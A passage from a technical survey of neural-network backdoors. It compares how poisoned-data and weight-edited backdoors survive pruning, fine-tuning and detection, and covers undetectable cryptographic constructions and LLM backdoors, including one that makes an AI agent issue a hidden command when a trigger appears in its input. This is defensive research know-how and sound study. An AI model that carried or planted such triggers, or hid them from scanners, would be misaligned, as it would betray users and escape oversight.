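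An experiment with weaker surrogates also suggests that the surrogate matters. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained generators with five small surrogate networks of 262,000 to 1.2 million weights. Before any defense, all five attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. After FE-tuning, the attack with the largest surrogate still succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the smallest. After FST, the rates were 87.1% and 43.9%. A better model of the target class evidently made a more durable trigger. However, FT-init left success above 98% in every case, so the surrogate's quality isn't the only factor.

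If the triggers push images toward the target class's features, some of them might fool a model that has no backdoor. Testing them on a clean model would show how much of DSA's success depends on poisoning. A defender who gets the poisoned data before training can also filter it. One filter, SampDetox, cut DSA's success rate to 17.0%.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

SSBA, the attack that beat DSA on some traffic-sign tests, also resisted pruning, although its designers did not optimize it for that. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained one network to hide a short string in an image and another to read it back. The noise that encodes the string depends on the image, even though the string is always the same.

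They attribute the resistance to the trigger's complexity. A fixed patch is simple enough for a few independent neurons to represent, and a defender can prune those. A trigger that changes with every image might need more neurons, which could overlap with the ones that clean images activate.

"Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers" compares how its attack, SSBA, and the Blended attack withstand pruning of the last convolutional layer. For each attack, 10% of the training images were poisoned in a 200-class ImageNet subset and in a set of photographs of 100 celebrities. After 20% of the neurons were pruned from ResNet-18, the Blended attack succeeded less than 10% of the time on both datasets, while SSBA still succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a VGG-16 network trained on the ImageNet subset, SSBA's success rate stayed above 95% after 60% of the neurons were pruned.

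Another of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. They added the noise made for one image to a different image. On ImageNet, this lowered attack success from 99.5% to 23.3%, as expected if each trigger fits only its own image. On faces, success was still 98.1%, so the model had learned something that nearly all the triggers had in common. Yet the backdoor survived pruning on faces too, so variation between triggers can't be the whole reason it survived there.

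Varying the trigger between images isn't enough to resist pruning either. Wu and Wang tested Input-Aware, which also gives every image its own trigger but requires the attacker to control training. When all triggered images had the same target class, Fine-Pruning reduced Input-Aware's attack success rate to 20.7%, compared with 65.4% for Blended, which uses a single fixed picture as its trigger. ANP reduced Input-Aware's rate to 0.9%.

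### Several triggers for several classes

Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, gave each of *N* target classes *M* separate triggers, any one of which activates the backdoor for that class. An attacker could use this to pass through several doors that recognize different faces. Each trigger is a grayscale version of a clean image from the target class, and one network hides it in other images. A second network is trained to recover the hidden picture, and a third is trained to tell altered images from clean ones, which keeps the triggers readable and faint.

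Hou and colleagues pruned backdoored models with five target classes and one trigger per class, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ten ImageNet classes. Attack success declined only slightly as they removed neurons, and clean accuracy fell first.

The attack resisted pruning about equally well with one trigger per class and with ten, so its resistance does not seem to come from having many triggers that each rely on different neurons. After ANP, the CIFAR-10 backdoor still had a success rate of 88.9% with one trigger per class and 90.9% with ten, and clean accuracy stayed at 93%. On traffic signs, the success rates were 98.9% and 98.4%, respectively.

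ANP's results on handwritten digits mean little because it ruined the models. Clean accuracy fell to 6% and 11%, and attack success fell to about 20%, the rate a model would get by assigning every image to one of the five target classes.

The resistance more likely comes from the content of the triggers. Hou and colleagues chose pictures from the target class so that the model would already be learning their features from clean images. DSA's surrogate and Grond's adversarial pattern exploit the same overlap. If a trigger consists of features that the model needs for normal classification, training is less likely to develop separate neurons for it. Comparing these triggers with unrelated pictures hidden by the same network would test this directly.

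### The argument from clean labels

*Temporal Poisoning*, published in July 2026, offers a more general reason why poisoned data might produce shared neurons. It studies spiking networks, in which a neuron accumulates input and fires a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. In many of these neurons the total decays over time, so their response depends on both the amount and the timing of the input. The training data come from event cameras, which record when each pixel becomes brighter or darker.

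The attacker changes only the timing of a recording's events, not their number or position. The strongest triggers pack the events into one of 16 time steps or move them toward the start. The altered recordings all come from the target class and keep their correct labels. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits filmed with an event camera, 59 altered recordings were enough for a 100% success rate. A clean model assigned triggered digits to the target class at most 1.2% of the time, so the backdoored model had learned the response from the poisoned data. Testing triggered inputs on a clean model would also be a useful control for DSA.

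The researchers then pruned the second-to-last layer of six types of model, keeping the loss of accuracy within their 4-point limit. Attack success didn't change in three of them. It fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, but the results varied so much over three training runs that these averages are unreliable.

The victim's own training changes the weights whether the poisoned data is clean-label or relabeled, and BadNets models trained on relabeled data still developed dedicated trigger neurons. The paper is therefore wrong to argue that clean-label poisoning has to rely on neurons already in use because it leaves the weights alone.

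Perhaps correct labels encourage sharing in some other way. Attacks on spiking networks with relabeled data can help test this. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) used relabeled data to plant a fixed patch, which still worked 100% of the time after Fine-Pruning and after CLP, both on N-MNIST and on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera. Clean accuracy barely changed. So a backdoor in a spiking network doesn't need clean labels to survive pruning, though these defenses may simply have been weak on such networks, since the patch also still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning alone.

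Earlier tests in *Sneaky Spikes* (Abad, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. With relabeled data, pruning alone often ruined clean accuracy and left attack success high. But the paper describes removing the most active neurons first, the reverse of the order in Fine-Pruning, which would damage normal classification regardless of which neurons carried the backdoor. Adding fine-tuning sharply reduced attack success in some settings, but most backdoors planted by poisoning only 0.1% or 1% of the data survived.

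Ordinary image classifiers provide a more direct test. Wu and Wang included two clean-label attacks, CLB and SIG, in their 2021 experiments. Fine-Pruning reduced their success rates to 3.4% and 0.3%, but fine-tuning alone did nearly as well, so those figures are weak evidence about pruning. ANP gives better evidence because it prunes without retraining. It reduced CLB to 4.0% and SIG to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.1 and 0.2 points, so these backdoors evidently relied on neurons the normal task hardly needed. Zhu and colleagues later failed to remove SIG with ANP, so the SIG result is uncertain, but the CLB result is enough to refute the idea that clean labels force a backdoor into shared neurons.

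Some clean-label attacks behave as the argument predicts. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy along with attack success on four image datasets. Clean labels are therefore compatible with the backdoor sharing neurons with normal classification, but they don't guarantee it.

The spiking backdoor might also have survived because the researchers pruned only one layer. Abad and colleagues showed that this can happen when the attacker controls training. They froze the last convolutional layer of a clean gesture recognizer while retraining the model on poisoned data, so the backdoor had to form in other layers. Fine-Pruning, which prunes that last convolutional layer, raised attack success from 79% to 89%.

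The order of training is another possible cause. The models in *Temporal Poisoning* learned their normal task before they received any poisoned recordings. The gesture recognizers, for instance, trained for 54 epochs on clean data and then for 10 on poisoned data. By then they had a full set of features, and adapting those may have been easier than developing new ones. That would favor shared neurons, but it would also do so for relabeled data.

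## Backdoors written directly into the weights

An attacker who edits a finished model's weights can choose which neurons carry the trigger, instead of leaving that to training. They can run the backdoor through a single neuron in each layer, or make every neuron in a layer respond to the trigger.

### Handcrafted backdoors

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edited trained image classifiers using only 50 to 250 sample images. They first switched off neurons one at a time to find those that had little effect on accuracy. In a convolutional network, altering any one of about 90% of the filters lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

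They picked the candidates that already responded most differently to clean and triggered images. In a fully connected layer, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, they took 3% to 10% of the neurons. They treated each neuron's clean and triggered activations as two bell curves and strengthened its incoming weights until the curves overlapped by less than 1%. Then they strengthened each neuron's connection to the target class. In convolutional layers, they overwrote a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, because a filter responds most strongly to a pattern that matches its own weights.

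Hong and colleagues designed their backdoor to survive the defenses they expected. They pruned their own model after each edit, and if pruning removed the edit, they moved it to other filters. They repeated this until pruning could not remove the edit without lowering accuracy by 3%. They made the changes large enough to survive random noise in the weights, but kept every edited filter weight below the largest weight already in its layer. To resist fine-tuning, they lowered the biases of the edited neurons in the fully connected layers so that these neurons output about zero on clean images and get no gradient from them.

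That last step makes the neurons dormant, and Fine-Pruning targets dormant neurons. This didn't matter in the tests because the researchers pruned only convolutional layers. A defender who also pruned the fully connected layers might have found the edited neurons.

The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on four datasets and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. It still worked at least 88% of the time after five epochs of fine-tuning, and adding noise to the weights or clipping them made almost no difference. After Fine-Pruning, handcrafted backdoors succeeded 89% and 96% of the time on photographs of house numbers, compared with 80% and 69% for backdoors planted with poisoned data. Handcrafting gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, where Fine-Pruning barely affected the poisoned backdoors. They succeeded 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the handcrafted ones.

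### One neuron per layer

Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), concentrated the backdoor as much as possible. Their attack, DFBA, uses one neuron in each layer before the output and needs no images at all. The neuron in the first layer acts as a switch. The attacker sets its weights to zero everywhere except where the trigger will go, then chooses the trigger pixels that excite it most. They set its bias so that its output for an image *x* is

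ReLU(λ − sum over trigger pixels *n* of |*w*ₙ · (*x*ₙ − δₙ)|)

where *w*ₙ is the neuron's weight for pixel *n*, δₙ is the trigger's value there, and λ is a small number, usually 0.1. If the trigger is present, the sum is zero and the neuron outputs λ. If the pixels differ from the trigger by more than a little, it outputs zero. Each later neuron on the path listens only to the one before it and amplifies the signal, and the last one raises the target class and lowers the others.

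The attack took less than a second per model without a graphics card. It succeeded 100% of the time in all ten models tested and reduced accuracy by less than 3 points. Only one clean test image, in one model, activated the path.

Cao and colleagues proved that if an image doesn't activate the path, the model classifies it exactly as it would with the path deleted. Clean images therefore produce no gradient for the path's weights, so fine-tuning shouldn't change those weights. But the theorem also means that a defender can prune the path without reducing accuracy on clean images.

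Xu and Koffas included DFBA in their 2025 tests on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 86.9% | 0.03% |
| ANP | 89.0% | 9.6% |
| CLP | 89.0% | 9.6% |
| RNP | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 86.7% | 10.1% |
| FT-SAM | 86.0% | 5.2% |
| I-BAU | 85.5% | 100% |
| FST | 82.8% | 57.6% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 84.5% | 100% |

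All four pruning methods worked. ANP, CLP and RNP lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, as the theorem predicts when a defender removes little besides the path.

I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), which both search for a trigger-like change before retraining, had no effect on the backdoor. Such searches usually follow gradients, making small changes to an image and keeping those that move the output in the desired direction. With DFBA, small changes to a clean image leave the switch at zero, so they provide no information about where the trigger is.

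The result for ordinary fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with the proof, which implies that attack success should have stayed at 100%. One possible reason is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. The signal passes through the path's weights one after another, so small reductions compound. If 17 weights in a row each shrank by 10%, only 17% of the signal would remain.

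DFBA survived pruning in the original paper, but Cao and colleagues adapted it to each pruning method and tested it on handwritten digits. Against Fine-Pruning, they let clean images activate the path too, though the trigger activated it much more strongly. Against CLP, they used a form of damping, keeping the weights along the path small and moving the amplification to the output layer, which CLP doesn't prune. The retest used default settings, so it probably measured the unadapted attack.

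The version adapted to Fine-Pruning also survived CLP and I-BAU, with the backdoor still succeeding 100% of the time on the digits. But its first-layer weights came from a random distribution with a standard deviation of 4,000, thousands of times larger than typical weights in such a network, so anyone who looked at them would probably notice their size.

### Dormant neurons in AI agents

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack on language models that also depends on very few neurons. Zeng and colleagues aimed it at AI agents, in which a language model issues commands to a computer. In the model's last feed-forward block, they edited neurons that had little effect on normal predictions. The edited neurons are nearly inactive on ordinary text, but together they produce a short command when the trigger appears in anything the agent reads. Unlike the decoy neurons of 2018, which did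 nothing, these neurons carry the backdoor.

Editing seven neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable in a model with 27 billion parameters, where it succeeded 51% to 84% of the time, depending on how many examples the researchers used to tune the edit.

Zeng and colleagues note that such neurons are natural candidates for pruning, but that this doesn't show whether any particular pruning rule would remove the attack. They chose neurons whose removal barely changed the model's predictions, while Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by average activation. These criteria may pick out different neurons, so only a direct test could show whether Fine-Pruning removes the attack.

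In a detection test, a scanner that examined only the weights, with no clean copy for comparison, flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. That false-alarm rate would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If 100 of 10,000 models had been edited this way, the scanner would flag about 91 of them, along with about 960 unedited ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

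Scanners like this one look for traces that a particular editing method leaves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could leave no usable trace. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

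Their constructions cover either observers who can only query the model or very simple networks. Two papers from May 2026 tried to extend the idea to modern image classifiers: Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. The claims differ in strength:

| Construction | Models covered | What the observer has | Status of the claim |
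|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, digital signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries, but not the weights | Proved, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | All the weights and the training data | Proved, if certain lattice or Sparse PCA problems are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained classifiers ending in fully connected ReLU layers | All the weights | Proved relative to a noise-added copy, if Sparse PCA is hard |
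| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | All the weights, but no clean model | Conjectured |

The signature construction adds a circuit beside the classifier that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The circuit treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones. The proof relies only on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who reads the weights may recognize the checking circuit.

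### A secret direction

The random-feature constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. An honest trainer draws each hidden neuron's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker does the same but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. In the ReLU version, each neuron's weight vector *g* comes from

honest: *g* ~ N(0, *I*)  backdoored: *g* ~ N(0, *I* + θ*vv*ᵀ)

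In the honest network, the weights vary independently with a variance of 1. In the backdoored network, their variance is higher by θ along a secret direction *v*. This direction is sparse, meaning it involves only a few of the inputs.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of *v* to the input. This raises the total in some hidden neurons and lowers it in others, and every shift is larger than it would be in a network without the backdoor. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the upward shifts have more effect and the layer's combined output rises. This design is nearly the opposite of DFBA, because every neuron in the layer carries part of the backdoor.

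In the toy layer of 100 neurons described earlier, a defender could easily detect a spread trigger by testing the right combination of neurons. Here, the defender has to find a secret combination of inputs from its faint effect on the weights. If *v* involves 22 of 512 inputs, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets. Some methods are faster than trying every set, but computer scientists believe that none is efficient when θ is small enough. This belief, called the Sparse PCA assumption, is unproved, but it follows from a standard conjecture about finding hidden clusters in random networks.

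Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the direction, so the construction stays secret only until someone captures such a pair.

### Extending the proof to trained networks

Trained weights don't follow a known random distribution, so there is no obvious clean version to compare a backdoored model with. Choudhary and colleagues construct one by adding random noise to some weights in a trained classifier's final, fully connected layers. To make the backdoored version, they add the same kind of noise plus small changes along secret sparse directions, which carry the trigger's signal from layer to layer. They prove that telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as Sparse PCA.

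They also prove that the noise-only version classifies every input the same way the original does, provided that the original's decisions aren't too close. So if the original is clean, the noise-only version is too, and a detector that never flags a clean model can't flag the backdoored version either.

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training wouldn't produce the noise-only model. In practice, a model-hosting site could reject any model whose final layers contain unexplained noise. It would wrongly reject noise-only models, but hardly anyone would upload those. The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible model, but a hosting site doesn't need one that accurate.

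The experiments also don't fully match the theory. The backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 points of clean accuracy, while the noise-only models should lose none. A defender who knew the original's accuracy could therefore tell the two apart by measuring their accuracy on an ordinary test set. The theorem describes what happens as layers become ever wider, so it guarantees little for a layer of a few hundred neurons.

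The attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the network. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. This measurement would be interesting even without the proof.

### Channels in latent space

Eggen and colleagues start from directions that the network has already learned. A classifier that can distinguish deer from horses must have a direction in its latent space that leads from one to the other. They find this direction by fitting a simple linear classifier to the activations of the two classes, and keep only its largest components. They then edit one layer to amplify the direction and design a faint trigger that pushes images along it. The attack turns one chosen class into another, so it is narrower than most attacks described so far.

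Because the direction isn't random, a defender could estimate it, and the Sparse PCA proof no longer applies. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still impractical because trained weights have many strong directions of their own. They limit the claim to defenders who can't train a clean model for comparison.

The tests covered 16 pairs of classes, using ordinary photographs and medical images. The trigger often worked on the unedited model too, so the edit's effect is the difference between the first two columns below. The four examples show how much that effect varied.

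| Classes and network | Unedited model | Edited model | After pruning | After clipping weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil → eosinophil, transformer | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% |
| Lymphocyte → monocyte, transformer | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% |
| Lymphocytes → debris, ResNet-18 | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% |
| Car → truck, transformer | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The paper overstates the backdoor's resilience when it describes a high success rate under every defense. In the second row, pruning removed about three quarters of the success rate that the edit had added, and in the third, clipping removed nearly all of it. In the fourth row, the trigger worked almost as well without the edit, so its survival is weak evidence of whether the defenses removed a backdoor. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16.

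The edit also noticeably lowered clean accuracy in some ResNet-18 models, from 94% to 89% in one trained on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 84% in one trained on tissue images. The transformers lost at most 3 points.

### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

A defender can apply the same repair to every model without knowing which ones have backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues draw this conclusion from their proof and call for more work on repairs that don't depend on detection. When they fine-tuned their backdoored models, attack success fell in some cases but not reliably.

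An attacker can block fine-tuning altogether. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but has zero gradients for every possible training objective. The rewritten network tolerates a change to any single weight, but the proof doesn't cover changes to many weights at once, such as pruning. Anyone who tried to fine-tune the network would also find it very odd that no data could train it. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor can both resist fine-tuning and stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

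A defender can also leave the weights alone, add random noise to several copies of each image, and average the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this neutralizes any backdoor, detectable or not, if the trigger is small compared with the noise. With Gaussian noise, a trigger one tenth the size of the noise's standard deviation can change the average output by at most 4% of its range.

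That guarantee doesn't help much against faint triggers that cover the whole image. Grond's CIFAR-10 trigger can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 out of 255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the trigger's L2 norm can be as much as 1.7. Noise with a standard deviation ten times as large, 17, would obliterate the picture. Weaker noise might still disrupt the trigger, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

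A customer who pays someone else to train a model could instead demand cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. Hong and colleagues recommend this because they doubt that any defense can remove every backdoor from a finished model. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the random-feature attacks follow the agreed procedure and tamper only with those numbers.

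## Whether evading a defense shows that the trigger is spread

Surviving pruning is weak evidence that a backdoor is distributed across the network, because ordinary backdoors often survive pruning too. Researchers often draw that conclusion anyway, as Wang and colleagues did about DSA. *Temporal Poisoning* uses the same kind of reasoning to conclude that a trigger sits in neurons that also do normal work, but a failed defense is weak evidence for that claim too.

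### Ordinary backdoors that survive Fine-Pruning

Xu and Koffas tested Fine-Pruning against 12 earlier attacks, and seven still succeeded more than 70% of the time. These included the plain Blended attack (99.99%) and BadNets (71.7%), although neither was designed to evade a defense. The success rate of SSDT, a deliberately stealthy attack, fell to 0.8%.

The same attack can also survive in one experiment and fail in another. The table gives attack success rates after Fine-Pruning. The first column of results comes from Xu and Koffas, and the other four from *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. In both studies, the defender had 5% of the training data.

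| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Xu and Koffas) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.7% | 100% | 58.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Blended | 99.99% | 14.0% | 17.7% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| Input-Aware | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 75.6% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 10.8% | 0.2% |

The Blended attack's success rate after the defense ranges from 0.4% to 99.99% across experiments. This could be because the backdoor is spread across many neurons in some models and concentrated in others, but the experiments also differed in poisoning rate, dataset and training settings, any of which could affect how well the defense works.

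A pruning defense can fail even against a backdoor concentrated in a few neurons, because it may rank neurons by a measure that misses the important ones, prune the wrong layer, or stop too early. *Robust Backdoor Removal* reports that the neurons existing defenses select are often not the ones that respond most to the trigger.

A successful defense is more informative than a failed one. If pruning a few neurons, without any retraining, removes the backdoor and barely changes clean accuracy, then the backdoor depended on those neurons and normal classification mostly did not. CLP's success against DFST is therefore good evidence that DFST's backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons, while CLP's failure against another attack could have many causes.

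### Pruning with the real trigger

A more direct test uses TAC, the average change in a neuron's output when the true trigger is added. Zheng and colleagues average the size of the change, while *Robust Backdoor Removal* averages the signed change. If a trigger raises a neuron's output by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the neuron's TAC is 2 by the first method and 0 by the second.

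Xu and Koffas used the first method on the 512 channels in the last block of ResNet-18, zeroing the weights of every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold. They tested ten of the 12 earlier attacks, and for each one, some threshold removed the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. Since the test left out only two attacks, it must have included at least five of the seven that had survived Fine-Pruning. The backdoors from those five attacks therefore relied on neurons that could be pruned safely.

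In the model backdoored with Grond, by contrast, few channels had an unusually high TAC, and pruning the highest-ranked ones lowered clean accuracy. Xu and Koffas concluded that Grond spreads the backdoor to more neurons. The flat distribution of TAC values supports this, but the loss of accuracy could also occur because the backdoor and the clean task share channels, since Grond's trigger imitates features of its target class, birds.

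Accuracy on each class could help distinguish the two explanations. Birds make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so losing the ability to recognize them would lower overall accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. A larger drop, or one that affected every class, would suggest that the pruned neurons were used for more than recognizing birds. The number of pruned neurons would also help, but Xu and Koffas plotted their results against the TAC threshold instead.

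Even a test with the real trigger can miss a concentrated backdoor. The defender in Tan and Shokri's experiments had the real trigger, but pruning still failed against their targeted attack because damping had made the activation changes small.

### Adding Grond's injection step to other attacks

Grond's results raise the question of whether backdoors have to be concentrated or ordinary training just tends to make them so. To test this, Xu and Koffas added Grond's injection step to other attacks. This step overwrites outlying channels after every training epoch. They then ran ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights.

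The injection step clearly raised attack success after ANP for BadNets (from 1%), Blended (from 0.3%), AdvDoor (from 29%), Narcissus (from 49%) and Adap-Blend (from 68%). It raised success only slightly for WaNet, Input-Aware and Bpp, an attack that alters an image's colors. All three had success rates of 3% or less after ANP without the step. When no defense was used, the step generally left clean accuracy and attack success unchanged.

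The gains suggest that at least some backdoors can work without the neurons that ANP normally finds. A BadNets patch looks the same with or without the injection step, so the difference must come from how the model was trained. Nothing in ordinary training discourages reliance on a few strong channels for the trigger, but the injection step does.

But surviving ANP is indirect evidence that a backdoor is spread across many neurons. The injection step may have spread these backdoors, moved them into neurons needed for normal classification, or made their weights less sensitive to noise. Measuring TAC in the retrained models, or pruning them by TAC, would help distinguish these possibilities.

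Xu and Koffas suggest that the other three attacks benefited less from the injection step because their triggers barely change the image, so the model needs prominent internal features to detect them. AdvDoor is a counterexample, since it uses the same faint perturbation as Grond, yet the step helped it considerably. Resemblance to the target class may matter more than faintness. AdvDoor's trigger already pushes images toward that class, whereas a slight warp or a change of colors has no obvious connection to it.

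Another of their measurements fits this explanation. They gave each feature in the model's last hidden layer a mask value between 0 and 1 and searched for the mask *m* that minimized

*L*(features × *m*) − *L*(features × (1 − *m*)) + λ · |*m*|

where *L* is the classification loss on clean images and |*m*| is the total of the mask values. The first term keeps features that classify clean images correctly. The second looks for leftover features that classify them badly, which the researchers treat as backdoor features. The loss from these leftover features was much higher than the loss from the normal ones for WaNet, Input-Aware and Bpp, the same three attacks that gained little from the injection step. The difference was less pronounced for AdvDoor, Narcissus, Adap-Blend and Grond.

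This suggests that the backdoors in the first three attacks are easier to separate from normal classification. But the mask measures how separable a backdoor is, not how many neurons it uses. A backdoor that uses 200 neurons could be easy to separate if normal classification doesn't need them, while one that uses only two could be hard to separate if normal classification needs both.

### What TAC misses

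TAC measures how much a neuron's activation changes but not how much that change affects the output. In the earlier toy example, each neuron in the spread backdoor and the single neuron in the damped backdoor shift by 0.5, so they all have the same TAC. But the damped neuron's output weight is 100 times larger, so it adds 50 to the output, while each spread neuron adds 0.5.

In the last hidden layer, a researcher who knows the trigger can correct for this. Class scores there are weighted sums of the activations, so the contribution of neuron *k* to the target class's lead over another class is

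*c*ₖ = (*w*ₖ,target − *w*ₖ,other) · Δₖ

where the two *w* terms are the neuron's weights for those classes and Δₖ is the average signed change in its activation. The effective number of neurons carrying the trigger is then

*N* = (sum of |*c*ₖ|)² / (sum of *c*ₖ²)

For the spread toy backdoor, *N* is 50² / (100 × 0.5²), or 100. For the concentrated one, it is 1, with or without damping. Measuring *N* would directly test whether the trigger is spread in the last layer, but not whether normal classification uses the same neurons.

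Earlier layers are harder to assess because neurons interact. Two neurons with the same TAC might both be essential to the backdoor, or either might activate it alone.

A backdoor that looks spread out in a late layer could still depend on a single channel in an early one. Xu and Koffas's TAC measurements cover 512 of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons, all near the end of the network, so they can't rule this out for Grond.

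A trigger can also be spread across neurons and still have a simple effect, if it always shifts the layer's activations in the same combined direction. *Robust Backdoor Removal* uses this possibility to estimate TAC without the trigger. For each class *k*, it finds the smallest vector *s* that moves every clean image into that class when added to the last hidden layer's activations:

minimize ½‖*s*‖², subject to (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · (*s* + *z*ᵢ) + (*b*ₖ − *b*ⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other class *j* and every image *i*

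Here *z*ᵢ is the latent representation of image *i*, and *w* and *b* are the last layer's weights and biases. The paper's version leaves out the biases. In the tests, the vector for the target class closely resembled the real TAC and was unusually short. On CIFAR-10, its length was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the average for all classes, while the shortest vector in a clean model was 1.48 below.

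Spreading a trigger doesn't necessarily hide it from this method. In the toy layer, the shortest vector that raises the sum by 50 shifts each of the 100 neurons by 0.5, as the spread trigger does. That vector has length 5, while one that shifts a single neuron by 50 has length 50. The method's main tests covered six attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet but not Grond.

### Sorting the attacks

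The next table classifies the attacks by what their designers built into the model or what researchers measured inside it. "Concentrated" means that the backdoor depends on relatively few neurons and the evidence doesn't show that normal classification also uses them.

| Attack | Evidence from inside the model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning-aware attack | Clean and triggered inputs use the same 3% to 15% of a layer in two of the models | Sharing |
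| Adversarial embedding, targeted version | The attacker scales down the neurons that a defense would prune | Damping |
| Adversarial embedding, general version, and Wasserstein Backdoor | Clean and triggered representations are similar in one layer | Probably sharing in that layer; spreading not established |
| Adap-Blend | Clean and triggered representations partly overlap | Possibly sharing; spreading not established |
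| DFST | Fewer neurons cross a fixed threshold, but CLP still removes the backdoor | Concentrated |
| Grond | Few channels have unusually high TAC, and pruning the highest lowers clean accuracy | Probably spreading, with some sharing |
| DSA, SSBA, M-to-N and *Temporal Poisoning* | Mainly the results of pruning | Undetermined |
| Handcrafted backdoors | The attacker edits a few filters and 3% to 10% of the neurons in fully connected layers | Concentrated |
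| DFBA | The attacker uses one neuron per layer | Concentrated; damping in the version adapted to CLP |
| Random-feature backdoor | The trigger affects neurons throughout the hidden layer | Spreading |
| Latent-direction attack by Eggen and colleagues | The attacker amplifies a direction that the model already uses to separate two classes | Sharing |
| *Lazare, veni foras* | The attacker edits fewer than ten neurons in a language model | Concentrated |

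Only two attacks in the table have good evidence of spreading. For the random-feature backdoor, the spreading follows from the construction, but the network has just one hidden layer of random weights. Of the two, only Grond works on modern image classifiers, and its evidence comes from TAC measurements in one block of one type of network.

### Measurements in language models

In 2026, researchers measured how several backdoors work inside language models, but these backdoors were not designed to resist pruning. Three of the studies come from overlapping teams at Inria, a French research institute, and use the Gaperon family of models. Gaperon's developers deliberately included harmless backdoors in the training data. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it switch to German.

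Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found strong evidence that backdoors that switch a model's output language share attention heads with ordinary processing of that language. They gave models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters a text with a fake trigger, then replaced one attention head's output with its average output for the real trigger. If this made the model more likely to continue in the target language, that head carried part of the backdoor. At most ten heads stood out. Between three and six of the top ten were also among the top ten for ordinary text in the target language, far more than expected by chance.

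In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined how the 8-billion-parameter model first recognizes the French trigger. They replaced the trigger with noise and restored one head at a time in four early layers. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. This is compatible with the earlier study, because that study's clearest shared heads for French were near the end of the model.

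The signal then passed through a single position in the text, the last word fragment of the trigger. Disrupting the model's activations at that position removed about 95% or more of the effect, but it could also make the model's output incoherent. The backdoor is therefore spread across many heads at one stage and later passes through one position. The activations at that position form a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the position is not a single neuron.

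The Gaperon results also suggest that backdoors aren't inherently concentrated. Ordinary training spread recognition of the trigger across many heads, even though no one tried to spread it.

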